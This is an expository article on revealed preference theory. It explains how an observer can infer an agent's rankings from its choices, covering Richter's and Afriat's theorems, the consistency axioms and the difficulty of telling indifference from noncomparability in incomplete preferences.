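# Inferring an agent's evaluation from its choices: revealed preference and the identification problem under incomplete preferences

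## What an observer sees and what an observer wants to know

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics and decision theory concerned with inferring preferences from choices. An observer records what an agent picks and what else was available, and tries to work out how the agent ranks the options.

Someone who takes an apple and leaves an orange presumably likes the apple more, but someone who doesn't care which fruit they get, or can't make up their mind, also has to take one. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that an undecided person must still choose, and that whatever they choose, a person with a complete ranking could have chosen it too. This is an identification problem. Data and assumptions *identify* a ranking if they leave only one candidate for it, and *set-identify* it if they leave a known set of candidates.

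### Samuelson's starting point

The economists who built the theory of consumer choice in the 1870s, among them William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras, explained demand by utility, which they took to be a quantity of pleasure. Nobody could observe this quantity. By the 1930s their successors had reduced utility to an ordering, in which a consumer ranks one bundle of goods above another but not by any particular amount. Hands traces this history in *The Road to Rationalization* and finds that each step was partly meant to tie the theory more closely to observation, although economists never agreed on exactly what the theory's observable content was.

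In a 1938 article, Paul Samuelson argued that the reformers had stopped halfway, because their own criticism also applied to them. If nobody knows by introspection how utility behaves, a critic can equally deny that anyone knows the rate at which a consumer would trade one good for another without loss. Samuelson thought even the newest theory still carried "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting with behaviour and requiring only that it be consistent: a consumer who takes one bundle when a second is available should take the second only when the first is not. A requirement of this kind now appears in textbooks as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

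Economists took up the mathematics of revealed preference more readily than Samuelson's definition of preference by choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most of them did not adopt the definition, and Samuelson may have come to doubt it too. Scholars still disagree about it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that standard economics does not deal with mental processes, while the philosopher Daniel Hausman answers that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. The identification problem exists for anyone who wants to know what the agent thinks of the options, but not for a strict behaviourist, who takes a preference to be nothing more than a pattern of choices and so has nothing further to infer.

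### Menus, choice functions and rankings

A *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion of choice. A *choice function* is a rule that gives, for each menu, the non-empty set of options the agent would choose from it. It is *single-valued* if that set always has exactly one member. (Some economists keep the name "choice function" for the single-valued kind and call the general kind a choice correspondence.)

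A set with two members needs interpretation, because a person who would choose either the apple or the orange still takes only one. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, read the set as all the options the agent picks as circumstances outside the model vary. An observer who sees one pick on one occasion therefore sees only one member of the set that the choice function assigns, and cannot tell whether there are others.

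Rankings are *binary relations*, which hold or fail to hold between one option and another. The basic relation here is "at least as good as". It is

- *reflexive* if every option is at least as good as itself;
- *complete* if, for any two options, at least one of them is at least as good as the other;
- *transitive* if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z.

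An agent's preference between A and B depends on whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at least as good as A. If only the first is true, A is *strictly better*, and the pair belongs to the strict part of the relation. If both are true, the agent is *indifferent*, and the pair belongs to the indifference part. If neither is true, the options are *noncomparable*, which a complete relation rules out. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, says that an indifferent agent judges the options equally valuable, while an agent who finds them noncomparable has no judgement about their relative value.

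A relation *rationalises* a choice function if it accounts for exactly the options chosen from each menu. This can mean that the chosen options are the *best* ones, each at least as good as everything else on the menu, or that they are the *undominated* ones, with nothing on the menu strictly better. The two definitions are equivalent only when the relation is complete. For example, if A and B are noncomparable, the menu {A, B} has no best option, but both options are undominated.

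### From a judgement to a pick

Suppose someone has two job offers, A at a law firm and B as a clarinettist in an orchestra. The pair comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They take the law job.

The person's *evaluation* is their judgement of which options are at least as good as which, and it may be incomplete. Their *decision strategy* is the rule that takes them from that evaluation to a pick, including whatever they do when the evaluation doesn't settle the choice. The observer sees only the pick. The person may have taken the law job because they thought it better, or because they thought the jobs equally good and accepted whichever letter came first, or because they found the careers impossible to compare and tossed a coin in private. If the coin had landed the other way, the same evaluation and strategy would have produced the opposite pick.

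An agent's *behavioural preference* is the relation that records which of two options the agent picks. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, formally distinguishes it from what this report calls the evaluation, whereas many economic models use a single relation for both. The distinction is also useful in psychology. *Choices without preferences (2025)* splits the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of "implementation", and matches these with two phases in the decision-maker's mind. Its main example is the endowment effect, people's reluctance to trade away what they already own. The paper argues that this reluctance comes from a conservative way of acting on an incomplete evaluation, and not, as it is usually explained, from losses weighing more than gains in the evaluation. If so, a researcher who reads the reluctance as strict preference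 mistakes a way of acting on the evaluation for part of the evaluation.

Nothing so far links the agent's strategy to its evaluation, and without such a link its choices are not evidence of that evaluation. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who, through some fault or a badly chosen rule of thumb, always acts so as to minimise their own happiness. This person's choices are consistent, and a relation rationalises them, but that relation reverses the person's evaluation. The usual remedy is to assume *compatibility*, which means that an agent never picks an option it judges strictly worse than the alternative. Danan finds this assumption natural in most economic settings but allows that addiction may be an exception.

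Under compatibility, an observer who sees the person pick A from {A, B} can conclude that the person does not judge B strictly better. A may be strictly better, the two may be equally good, or they may be noncomparable, so the evaluation is set-identified. If the observer also assumes that the evaluation is complete, noncomparability is ruled out, and Danan proves that behaviour and evaluation can then differ only over pairs between which the agent is indifferent.

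Cailloux and Destercke (2017) argue in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* that whether it is safe to assume completeness depends partly on what one means by a preference. They count an attraction to one option as a preference only if it lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the question is posed. They then cite experiments in which it doesn't survive. In one, Amos Tversky and colleagues described two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 did a matching task, filling in the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of them gave answers that favoured the full clean-up.

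This is incompleteness under Cailloux and Destercke's definition, but the figures are also consistent with complete preferences. A defender of completeness can say that each person has a full ranking that one of the two questions measures badly, or can restrict the word "preference" to what people do when choosing. The experiment does weaken the idea that any reasonable way of asking will reveal the same ranking.

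The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in preference that further thought would close in exactly one way, gaps that it could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing would close. A person choosing between law and music may have the first kind if she hasn't yet read the orchestra's contract, or the last kind if she has read everything and still sees no common basis for comparing the two. She may take the law job in either case, so her choice alone doesn't show which kind of gap she has.

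### What a planner gets wrong

Behaviour may be enough for an observer who only wants to predict the next choice, but it is not enough to judge whether a change would leave people better off. Danan gives a small example of what can go wrong.

A planner has to choose between two social alternatives, A and B, where B is the status quo. Two people are affected. The first judges A strictly better and picks it when asked. The second is indifferent but has to pick one, and picks B. Moving from B to A would make the first person better off and the second no worse off, each by their own judgment. Economists call a change that benefits at least one person and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. But the planner sees only the picks. The planner reads each one as a strict preference, concludes that the two people want opposite things and that neither alternative is better for everyone, and leaves B in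 place.

If the second person instead finds A and B noncomparable, the picks are the same, but the second person now judges A neither worse than B nor at least as good. The planner can therefore no longer say that the move is harmless by that person's own judgement. Learning only that the second pick did not express a strict preference would not help the planner much, because the case for the move depends on whether the person was indifferent or found the options noncomparable.

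Sometimes an agent's choices never reveal the relevant judgement. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b*. Both like it best when both play *a*, next best when both play *b*, and least when they fail to match. A player's choices can show that they want to match the other player, but not that they prefer both playing *a* to both playing *b*, because neither player ever chooses between those two outcomes. An observer needs that comparison to say that the players are stuck in a bad outcome when both play *b*.

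### The small-improvement test

An observer can, at least in principle, distinguish indifference from noncomparability. Let A+ be the law job plus a small sum of money, say $100, and let B+ be the orchestra seat plus the same sum. Assume that the person prefers more money to less, so that A+ is strictly better than A, and B+ is strictly better than B.

If A and B are equally good, then A+ should be better than B, because it is better than A. An indifferent person should therefore prefer whichever option gets a bonus, however small. But many people who hesitate between a job in law and a job in music would still hesitate if one of them came with an extra $100. If neither job is better than the other, and A+ is still not better than B, then A and B are noncomparable rather than equally good.

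| Judgement of A and B | A+ compared with B | A compared with B+ |
|---|---|---|
| A strictly better | A+ better | A better, if the bonus is small enough |
| Equally good | A+ better | B+ better |
| Noncomparable | May still be noncomparable | May still be noncomparable |
| B strictly better | B better, if the bonus is small enough | B+ better |

The third row uses the word "may" because noncomparable options need not pass the test. A large enough bonus will often settle a hard choice, and a small one might settle an easier one. The idea behind the test goes back to a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it from Savage to Duncan Luce, who in 1958 credited a version to Howard Raiffa, then to Raz's example of two careers, and then to Ruth Chang, who named it the small improvement argument.

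Inferring "A+ is better than B" from "A+ is better than A, and A is as good as B" assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy PI-transitivity, the part of transitivity that joins a strict preference (P) to an indifference (I). Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove in *Small amendment arguments* that the test establishes noncomparability between A and B exactly when the agent's ranking of the options involved has this property. Without it, some complete ranking without cycles always fits the same facts.

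An agent can have such a ranking if it registers a difference in value only when the difference exceeds one unit, and otherwise treats the options as tied. Suppose A is worth 0, B 0.6 and A+ 1.1. The agent judges A+ better than A, since the gap is 1.1, but ties B with both A and A+. It ranks every pair, yet adding the bonus to A does not make it prefer A+ to B. Actual people may be somewhat like this. In an old example, nobody can taste the difference one grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee, yet a drinker who is indifferent at every step from no grains to 999 can enjoy the first cup and dislike the last.

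*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* goes further, arguing that the test can persuade only those who already had reason to favor transitivity over completeness. Anyone who trusts completeness more can start from it and reject transitivity instead. That seems right about what rationality demands. The objection is less damaging for an observer who states transitivity as an assumption alongside compatibility, so that readers can reject it.

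Philosophers also disagree about what the test shows when it works. Some, following John Broome, think there is no fact about which job is better or whether they are equal, much as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On that view, the test shows only that it is indeterminate whether the jobs are equal. Chang holds that A and B are "on a par", which is a fourth comparative relation. Parity counts as noncomparability under the definitions used here, because an agent who judges two options to be on a par judges neither to be at least as good as the other.

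The test uses the person's judgements, but the observer sees only their picks. Suppose the person takes A over B, and then also takes A over B+, the orchestra seat with the bonus. Given compatibility and transitivity, these picks rule out indifference, since an indifferent person would have chosen B+. They don't establish noncomparability, because someone who firmly prefers the law would make the same two picks as someone who cannot compare the careers and settles all such cases in favour of the law.

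## From choices to a binary relation: Arrow, Richter and Sen

An observer can summarise a record of choices as a binary relation before taking any view of the judgement behind it. The summary loses nothing if the relation alone is enough to work out what the agent chooses from each menu. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, economists established when such a relation exists. Most of their theorems assume that the observer knows every option the agent would choose from each observed menu, but a single pick shows only one of them.

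### Three relations from one record

Suppose a customer eats in a canteen where the dishes change from day to day.

- From {curry, pie, salad} she takes the curry.
- From {pie, soup} she takes the pie.
- From {salad, soup} she would take either.

An option X is *directly revealed* at least as good as Y if the agent chooses X from some menu that contains Y. In symbols, X R Y if there is a menu S with X in C(S) and Y in S, where C(S) is the set of options the agent chooses from S. In the record above, curry R pie, curry R salad, pie R soup, salad R soup, and soup R salad. The direct comparison is strict if the agent chooses X from a menu and rejects Y there.

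The *transitive closure* of R adds every comparison that follows from a chain of direct ones. R places curry above pie and pie above soup, so the closure places curry above soup, although the two never appeared together. It also places pie above salad, because R places pie above soup and soup above salad. The customer never chose pie when salad was available, because she had the curry on the one day when both were there.

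The *pair relation*, which some authors call the base relation, uses only two-option menus. X is at least as good as Y if the agent chooses X from {X, Y}. The canteen record shows only that pie beats soup and that salad ties with soup. Curry isn't compared with anything.

Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *Rationalizability of Choice Functions on General Domains Without Full Transitivity*, credit Samuelson with observing that any relation by which the chosen options are the best ones must contain R, which makes R the natural starting point. If that relation is also transitive, it must contain the closure as well. Here the closure ranks all four dishes, with curry first, pie second, and salad and soup tied last, although only two of the six possible pairs appeared as two-option menus.

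### Richter's theorem

Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, proved that some complete and transitive relation rationalises a choice function if and only if the function satisfies the *congruence axiom*. A relation rationalises a choice function when the options chosen from each menu are exactly the best ones on it. Congruence is the condition that if a chain of direct comparisons leads from X to Y, and the agent chooses Y from a menu that contains X, then it chooses X from that menu too. The theorem holds for any collection of menus and any kind of option.

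The canteen record could include a fourth day, on which the customer faces {curry, soup} and takes only the soup. A chain runs from curry through pie to soup, so congruence requires her to choose the curry as well. Because she doesn't, no transitive relation can reproduce the record, since it would have to place soup above curry, curry above pie and pie above soup.

One half of the theorem is quick to check. Suppose a complete and transitive relation reproduces the choices. Then a chain from X to Y means X is at least as good as Y. If Y is among the best options on a menu that contains X, then X is too, so the agent also chooses X.

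To prove the other half, Wakker's *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Revealed Preference* (1989) draws each option as a point, with an arrow from X to Y whenever the agent chooses X from a menu containing Y. The proof then takes three steps.

1. The transitive closure already reproduces the choices. If the agent chooses X from a menu, arrows lead from X to everything on it. Conversely, suppose that chains lead from X to everything on some menu. The agent chooses something from that menu, say Z. A chain leads from X to Z, so by congruence the agent chooses X as well.
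2. The closure may leave some pairs unlinked. Take such a pair and add an arrow between the two options, in either direction. No chain connected them before, so the new arrow cannot close a loop. Repeat this until every pair has a link.
3. The added arrows do no damage. If the agent chose Z from a menu and rejected X, an arrow leads from Z to X, and by congruence no chain leads back. The additions close no loops, so there is still no chain back. X therefore stays strictly below Z and out of the best set.

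With finitely many options, the second step ends on its own. With infinitely many, Wakker uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to show that the process can be completed. Edward Szpilrajn proved the underlying result in 1930, that any transitive relation extends to a complete one.

The direction of each arrow added in the second step is arbitrary, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose the observer had seen only two choices, pie from {pie, soup} and curry from {curry, salad}. Six of the 24 strict orderings of the four dishes place pie above soup and curry above salad, and all six reproduce both choices. So does the incomplete relation from the first step, which contains no comparison between pie and curry. In Wakker's statement of the theorem, if any transitive relation makes the chosen options best, then a complete and transitive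 one does so too. A theorist can therefore always add the completeness in Richter's theorem, so it is no evidence that the agent can rank every option.

### The weak and strong axioms

Congruence covers chains of any length, which makes it laborious to check. Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference*, in its general form, covers only direct comparisons. It requires that if the agent chooses X from a menu and rejects Y, it never chooses Y from a menu that contains X. The four-day canteen record satisfies the weak axiom because the customer never reverses a direct comparison between two dishes, even though the choices run in a circle from curry to pie to soup and back to curry.

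The *strong axiom* extends the prohibition to chains. If a chain of strict direct comparisons leads from X to Y, the agent never chooses Y from a menu that contains X. Hendrik Houthakker proposed a condition of this kind for consumers in 1950. *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura 2009) states Houthakker's axiom in a general form, equivalent to congruence, in which the links of the chain may be ties and the agent may not choose Y while rejecting X. The two chain conditions are equivalent when the agent always chooses exactly one option, but they differ when ties are possible.

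For example, the agent who registers only differences of more than one unit ties the orchestra seat B with both the law job A and the law job with the bonus, A+. It would take either option from {A, B} and either from {B, A+}, but only A+ from {A, A+}. If these three pairs are the whole record, the agent's choices satisfy the weak and strong axioms. They violate Houthakker's axiom because a chain of ties leads from A through B to A+, yet the agent rejects A in favour of A+.

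If the observer now offers all three jobs together, the weak axiom fails whatever the agent chooses. For instance, if the agent chooses A+ and B, it has rejected A in favour of B, although it was willing to take A from {A, B}. More generally, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that, for a choice function defined on all finite menus, the weak axiom alone guarantees a complete and transitive relation that reproduces the choices. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1971 that the function only needs to be defined on all pairs and triples.

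Wakker's proof uses the triples to reduce chains of choices to direct comparisons. Suppose the weak axiom holds, the agent has chosen X somewhere in the presence of Y, and it has chosen Y somewhere in the presence of Z. If it chooses Z from {X, Y, Z}, it must also choose Y, because rejecting Y in favour of Z would violate the axiom. If it chooses Y, it must also choose X for the same reason. It therefore chooses X in every case, which gives a direct comparison between X and Z. Repeating the argument shortens longer chains one link at a time, so the weak axiom, the strong axiom and congruence are equivalent.

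The argument depends on the record containing three-option menus. Without them, an agent can pick X from {X, Y}, Y from {Y, Z} and Z from {X, Z} and still satisfy the weak axiom. Checking chains of three options can also miss a contradiction. Bossert and colleagues describe an agent who picks X from {X, Y}, Y from {Y, Z}, Z from {Z, W} and W from {X, W}. Every chain through three of these options passes, and the contradiction appears only when the observer checks the full cycle of four. They also prove that if the record contains every two-option menu, checking chains of three options is sufficient, even if the record has no three-option menus.

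In Samuelson's and Houthakker's consumer theory, the menus are budget sets, each containing every bundle of goods that the consumer can afford, and none of them is a pair or a triple. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Hugh Rose showed in 1958 that the weak axiom implies the strong one when there are only two goods, and David Gale showed in 1960 that it does not when there are three or more. Samuelson's original axiom was therefore too weak to do everything that utility theory did. Houthakker's stronger axiom was enough, but it also reintroduced utility, since a consumer who satisfies it behaves exactly like one who maximises an ordinal utility function.

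Arrow and Sen both defended the use of pairs and triples. Arrow argued that the reasons for believing the weak axiom concern comparisons between two things and don't depend on the shape of budget sets. Sen argued in 1973 that someone who assumes the weak axiom, rather than testing it, has no grounds for limiting it to market choices. This is persuasive for a theorist deciding what to assume, but not much help to an observer who has a list of purchases and wants to know whether the shopper is consistent.

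*A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (He 2012) shows that the equivalence can hold without pairs. The observer needs a family of menus in which each option is chosen from at least one menu, and must also observe the menus formed by merging any two or three members of the family. With options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, five menus can suffice: {*d*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*, *d*}, {*a*, *c*, *d*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}. He suggests that price cuts and wholesale offers produce such merged budget sets. The condition is still demanding, because the observer can't know in advance which options the agent will choose, and the theorem doesn't apply if the agent never chooses one of them.

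### Alpha, beta and gamma

Sen also broke consistency into smaller parts, each of which concerns what happens when a menu grows or shrinks.

- *Alpha*: if the agent chooses X from a menu, it chooses X from every smaller menu that still contains X.
- *Beta*: if the agent chooses both X and Y from a menu, then from any larger menu it chooses both of them or neither.
- *Gamma*: if the agent chooses X from each of two menus, it chooses X from the menu that combines them.

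Three agents with simple scoring rules show how each property can fail. The first chooses the highest-scoring option when there are two, but accepts any option within one point of the top when there are three. The second, from the job example, accepts any option that no other option on the menu beats by more than one point. The third adds up how far an option trails each of its rivals on the menu and rejects it if the total is more than one point.

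| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of X, Y, Z | 10, 9, 6 | 1.1, 0.6, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Choice from {X, Y} | X | X, Y | X, Y |
| Choice from {Y, Z} | Y | Y, Z | Y, Z |
| Choice from {X, Z} | X | X | X, Z |
| Choice from {X, Y, Z} | X, Y | X, Y | X, Y |
| Property that fails | Alpha | Beta | Gamma (and beta) |

All three agents accept X and Y, but not Z, from the full menu, so the observer can detect the failures only by comparing menus. The first agent accepts Y from the full menu but not from {X, Y}. The second accepts both Y and Z from {Y, Z}, but drops Z and keeps Y when X is added. The third accepts Z from {X, Z} and from {Y, Z}, but not from the full menu.

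In *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and Dong (2022) give an example with the first agent's pattern of choices. They also state that, when the observer knows the choices from every finite menu, alpha and gamma both hold exactly when a complete relation without cycles of strict preference reproduces those choices. Alpha makes the pair relation and the directly revealed relation coincide, because an option chosen from a large menu is still chosen when the menu shrinks to a pair containing it. Gamma ensures that an option chosen in every pairwise comparison on a menu is also chosen from the whole menu. Strict preference cannot contain a cycle, because the agent would then have nothing to choose from a menu made up of the options in that cycle.

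Alpha and beta together hold exactly when the relation is transitive as well as complete. The reason is that, with pairs in the record, they imply the weak axiom. Suppose the agent chooses X and rejects Y from one menu, but chooses Y from another that contains X. By alpha it chooses both from {X, Y}. By beta it should then choose both or neither from the first menu, and it did not. Arrow's theorem does the rest. (Arrow had used a single condition with the same effect: when a menu shrinks and some of the chosen options remain, the agent chooses exactly those.)

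So a relation reproduces the second agent's choices, but it isn't transitive, because X beats Z while Y ties with both. No relation reproduces the choices of the other two agents. The first agent's pair relation ranks X over Y over Z, but it predicts the wrong choice from the full menu.

Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, gives a starker example. Offered two fruits at a time, a shopper chooses apples over bananas, kiwis and dates, is willing to take either bananas or kiwis, and chooses both of those over dates. Offered all four, the same shopper would take apples or dates. An observer who tested only pairs would find a complete and transitive ranking with dates at the bottom, and would not learn that the shopper might choose dates from the full set. Schenone concludes that the weak axiom ensures two separate things, that the relation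 over pairs is an ordering and that it reproduces the choices, and gives an axiom for each. The example does not settle whether such a shopper is making a mistake, and Sen came to doubt that anyone could judge consistency without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

In all these results, the pair relation is complete by construction. A choice function must return at least one option from every menu, so each pair produces a comparison in one direction or both. If an agent has no ranking of X and Y, the choice function still records it as choosing one of them or as willing to take either.

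### Best or undominated

The results so far mostly describe the chosen options as best. The second agent in the table shows why it matters whether an observer describes them as best or undominated.

One explanation of that agent's choices is that it picks the best options under a relation in which X beats Z and Y ties with both. This relation is complete but not transitive. Another is that it picks the undominated options under a relation in which X beats Z and Y is noncomparable with both, which is transitive but not complete. Both explanations fit every choice in the column. No transitive relation makes the chosen options best. The agent is willing to choose Z when Y is available and Y when X is available, so transitivity would make Z at least as good as X, which contradicts X beating Z.

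Bossert and colleagues show that such translations are always available. Any relation can be made complete by turning every noncomparable pair into a tie. This leaves the strict comparisons unchanged, so the undominated options under the old relation are exactly the best options under the new one. Conversely, deleting all ties between different options from a complete relation leaves the same options undominated. If the strict comparisons are transitive, the resulting relation is too.

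Transitivity is therefore a weaker requirement when the chosen options are undominated than when they are best, because it applies only to the strict comparisons and not also to the ties. The second agent therefore breaks the weak axiom but satisfies a weaker one designed for incomplete preferences.

More notions of rationalisation are distinct when the record contains few menus. Bossert and colleagues vary whether the chosen options must be best or just undominated, how transitive the relation must be, and whether it must be complete or reflexive. Considering every combination, they find eight non-equivalent notions on arbitrary menus. When the record includes all one-option and two-option menus, three remain, and they differ only in whether the relation must be fully transitive, transitive in its strict part, or just free of strict cycles.

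### Afriat's theorem and the common framework

In 1967 Sydney Afriat started from the kind of data economists have, a finite list of prices and purchases. Each entry records the bundle the consumer bought, but not any others that would have done just as well.

Suppose bread costs $1 and cheese $2, and a shopper buys one loaf and two cheeses for $5. Later bread costs $2 and cheese $1, and the shopper buys two loaves and one cheese, again for $5. Each time, the shopper could have bought the other bundle for $4 and had a dollar left over. If more is always better, each bundle must be strictly better than the other, which is impossible.

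Afriat called the condition that excludes such cases cyclical consistency. Economists now usually use Hal Varian's equivalent formulation from 1982, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper's purchases form a circle in which the next bundle was affordable each time, the axiom requires that next bundle to have cost exactly as much as the one bought, never less. The strong axiom, as economists apply it to budgets, excludes all circles of different bundles. It suits a consumer who has a single best bundle in each budget, whereas the generalised axiom allows ties.

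By Afriat's theorem, the purchases satisfy this condition if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as anything else the consumer could afford. The usual proof derives a set of linear inequalities from the condition and uses their solution to construct the function. This function is also concave, so a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either.

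Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, remark that economists had developed Richter's abstract approach and Afriat's empirical one with little contact between the two. Richter's theorem holds for menus of any kind of object, and its condition is stated only in terms of sets and choices. But it assumes that the observer knows everything the agent would choose and that every rejected option is strictly worse than the chosen ones. Afriat's approach assumes neither, so a bundle the consumer did not buy may have been just as good as the one purchased.

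If a rejected option may always be as good as the chosen one, then a relation that ranks all options as equally good is compatible with any choices. Neither Afriat's theorem nor Richter's lets an observer infer a strict preference from the pick alone. Afriat's theorem rules out some patterns of choice only because it assumes that more is better, which the record of choices does not show. Richter's theorem rules some out because the observer already knows that the rejected options would not have been acceptable.

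Nishimura and colleagues cover both cases by describing the observer's knowledge as the set of choice functions compatible with what the observer has seen. If the observer sees one pick from each menu, the set contains every choice function that includes those picks. If the observer knows all the acceptable options in each menu, the set contains just one choice function.

They also add a dominance relation, which ranks one option above another when everyone would agree it is better. For bundles of goods, this might mean having more of every good. For lotteries over money, it might be *first-order stochastic dominance*, which holds when, for every amount, one lottery gives at least as high a chance as the other of winning that amount or more.

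In their later paper, *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) combine the dominance relation with the directly revealed one and take the transitive closure. The choices are consistent if this closure never ranks X at least as high as Y when Y strictly dominates X. This holds exactly when some complete and transitive relation respects dominance and makes every observed choice one of the best on its menu. The proof again relies on Szpilrajn's extension. For budget data the condition reduces to Afriat's. A stricter condition holds exactly when some such relation makes the chosen options the only best ones on each menu. It reduces to Richter's congruence when no option dominates any other.

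The general theorem does not yield Afriat's concave utility function. Suppose a shopper faces the same prices twice and buys two different bundles of equal cost. Under any concave utility function that fits these purchases, every mixture of the two bundles, such as half of each, is exactly as good as either bundle. But Nishimura and colleagues construct a relation that fits the same purchases and ranks both bundles strictly above any mixture of them.

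Both relations are complete and transitive, and both respect the rule that more is better, but they differ on how the shopper evaluates a mixture. When their conditions hold, the theorems recover a relation that reproduces the recorded choices.

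## Why choices do not fix the evaluation behind them

The theorems recover the agent's behavioural preference. An observer can infer little about the agent's evaluation from this relation, which is clearest when the data are perfect. Suppose the observer knows what the agent picks from every menu, the agent always picks exactly one option, and the picks satisfy all the consistency axioms. Behavioural preference is then a strict ranking of the options, without ties or gaps, and the observer knows all of it.

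### What compatibility allows

X B Y means that the agent picks X from {X, Y}, and X P Y means that the agent judges X strictly better than Y. The observer knows B and wants to know P. For each pair that P leaves unranked, the observer also wants to know whether the agent is indifferent between the options or finds them noncomparable.

Compatibility is the only link between the two relations. It requires that if the agent judges X strictly better than Y (X P Y), it picks X over Y (X B Y). But the agent may also pick X over Y when it is indifferent between them or finds them noncomparable.

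The identification problem is to find every evaluation whose strict part lies inside B. If the evaluation doesn't have to be transitive, each pair of options has three candidate evaluations, regardless of how the agent evaluates the other pairs. An observer who has seen every choice among three options therefore still has 27 (3 × 3 × 3) candidate evaluations of the whole set.

Danan gives an example with two goods, say apples and oranges. A shopper always takes the basket with more fruit in total, and if the totals are equal, the one with more apples. Her evaluation may match her choices exactly. Or she may care only about the total, and take the extra apples out of habit. Or she may not care about fruit at all, and choose entirely out of habit. Danan assumes that the evaluation is complete, but without that assumption, the shopper may think one basket better only if it has more of one fruit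 and no less of the other, and have no view about any other pair. Danan shows that requiring continuity and a condition that rules out satiation leaves only the evaluation by total, but this result also relies on completeness.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose the agent picks x over y, x over z and y over z, and picks x when all three are available. These picks give three strict comparisons. Seven of their eight subsets are transitive and could be the strict part of the agent's evaluation. The eighth has x over y and y over z but not x over z.

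| Strict judgements | The remaining pairs | Possible evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| x over y, x over z, y over z | None | 1 |
| x over y, x over z | y and z tied or noncomparable | 2 |
| x over z, y over z | x and y tied or noncomparable | 2 |
| x over y | z noncomparable with both | 1 |
| x over z | y noncomparable with both | 1 |
| y over z | x noncomparable with both | 1 |
| None | All tied, all noncomparable, or one tied pair with the third option noncomparable | 5 |

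The last column separates indifference from noncomparability, assuming that the whole evaluation, including ties, is transitive. That assumption sometimes rules out ties. For instance, if x over y is the only strict judgement, z can't tie with y, because x would then also be better than z. Nor can z tie with x, because z would then be better than y, and the agent picked y over z.

The table adds up to 13 evaluations. Three options have 29 possible transitive evaluations, so the picks eliminate 16, each of which contains a strict judgement against a pick. If the observer also assumes completeness, only four remain: the full ranking, the two with a single tie, and the one in which everything ties. A ranking of four options contains six strict comparisons, and 40 of the 64 subsets of those comparisons are transitive.

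An agent that judges nothing strictly better than anything else, as in the bottom row, satisfies compatibility whatever it picks. So if we assume only compatibility and transitivity, no number of picks can establish even one strict judgement.

### An agent whose gaps leave no trace

An agent with an incomplete evaluation need never choose inconsistently, so its choices may not reveal that the evaluation is incomplete. Theorists use Szpilrajn's theorem to complete a relation built from choices, and the agent can complete its own relation in the same way and then choose by the completed one.

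1. Start with any agent whose strict judgements form a strict partial order, which means that they are transitive and never place an option above itself. The order may leave any number of pairs unranked.
2. By Szpilrajn's theorem, some complete strict ranking L agrees with every one of these judgements.
3. Let the agent pick, from each menu, the option that comes highest in L.
4. The picks are compatible with the evaluation. If the agent judges X strictly better than Y, then X is above Y in L, so the agent never picks Y when X is available.
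5. The picks also satisfy congruence, the weak and strong axioms, and Sen's alpha, beta and gamma, because they maximise a complete and transitive ranking.

A second agent whose evaluation is L itself would make the same pick from every menu as the first, although the second ranks every pair of options and the first may rank hardly any. Danan's remark that a decided person could have made any choice an undecided person makes therefore holds for a whole lifetime of choices.

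The person in the earlier example has offers from a law firm (A) and an orchestra (B), and the same offers with a $100 bonus (A+ and B+). If she judges only that A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, six of the 24 strict rankings of the four offers agree with her, and she could choose by any of them. If she uses the ranking A+, A, B+, B, she takes the law job whenever it is offered, as someone devoted to the law would.

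If she chooses by a ranking L that orders the offers A+, B+, A, B from first to last, she takes the law job when the pay is equal (A over B) and the better-paid job otherwise (B+ over A). An indifferent person with a slight habit of choosing law would make the same choices, so the small-improvement test, applied to what she picks, would wrongly suggest that she finds the careers equally good. She could choose this way for bonuses of every size if L ranked all offers, with or without a bonus, by pay first and career second.

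The argument requires the agent to use one fixed ranking. An agent that fills gaps in its preferences case by case may reveal those gaps through its choices. Suppose the person considers her offers in the order they arrived, A, then B, then A+, and accepts the first that no other available offer beats. Offered two at a time, she picks A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A, so her choices form a circle. Such circles can expose her to a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave her poorer. If her evaluation were complete and transitive, the same habit would only break ties and could never produce a circle.

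Even so, her circular choices do not prove that her evaluation has gaps. The agent who notices only differences of more than one unit has a complete evaluation, and would make the same three picks if she had the same habit. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) lists several possible causes of circular choices, including indecision, imprecise assessment of the goods, and conflict between members of a household.

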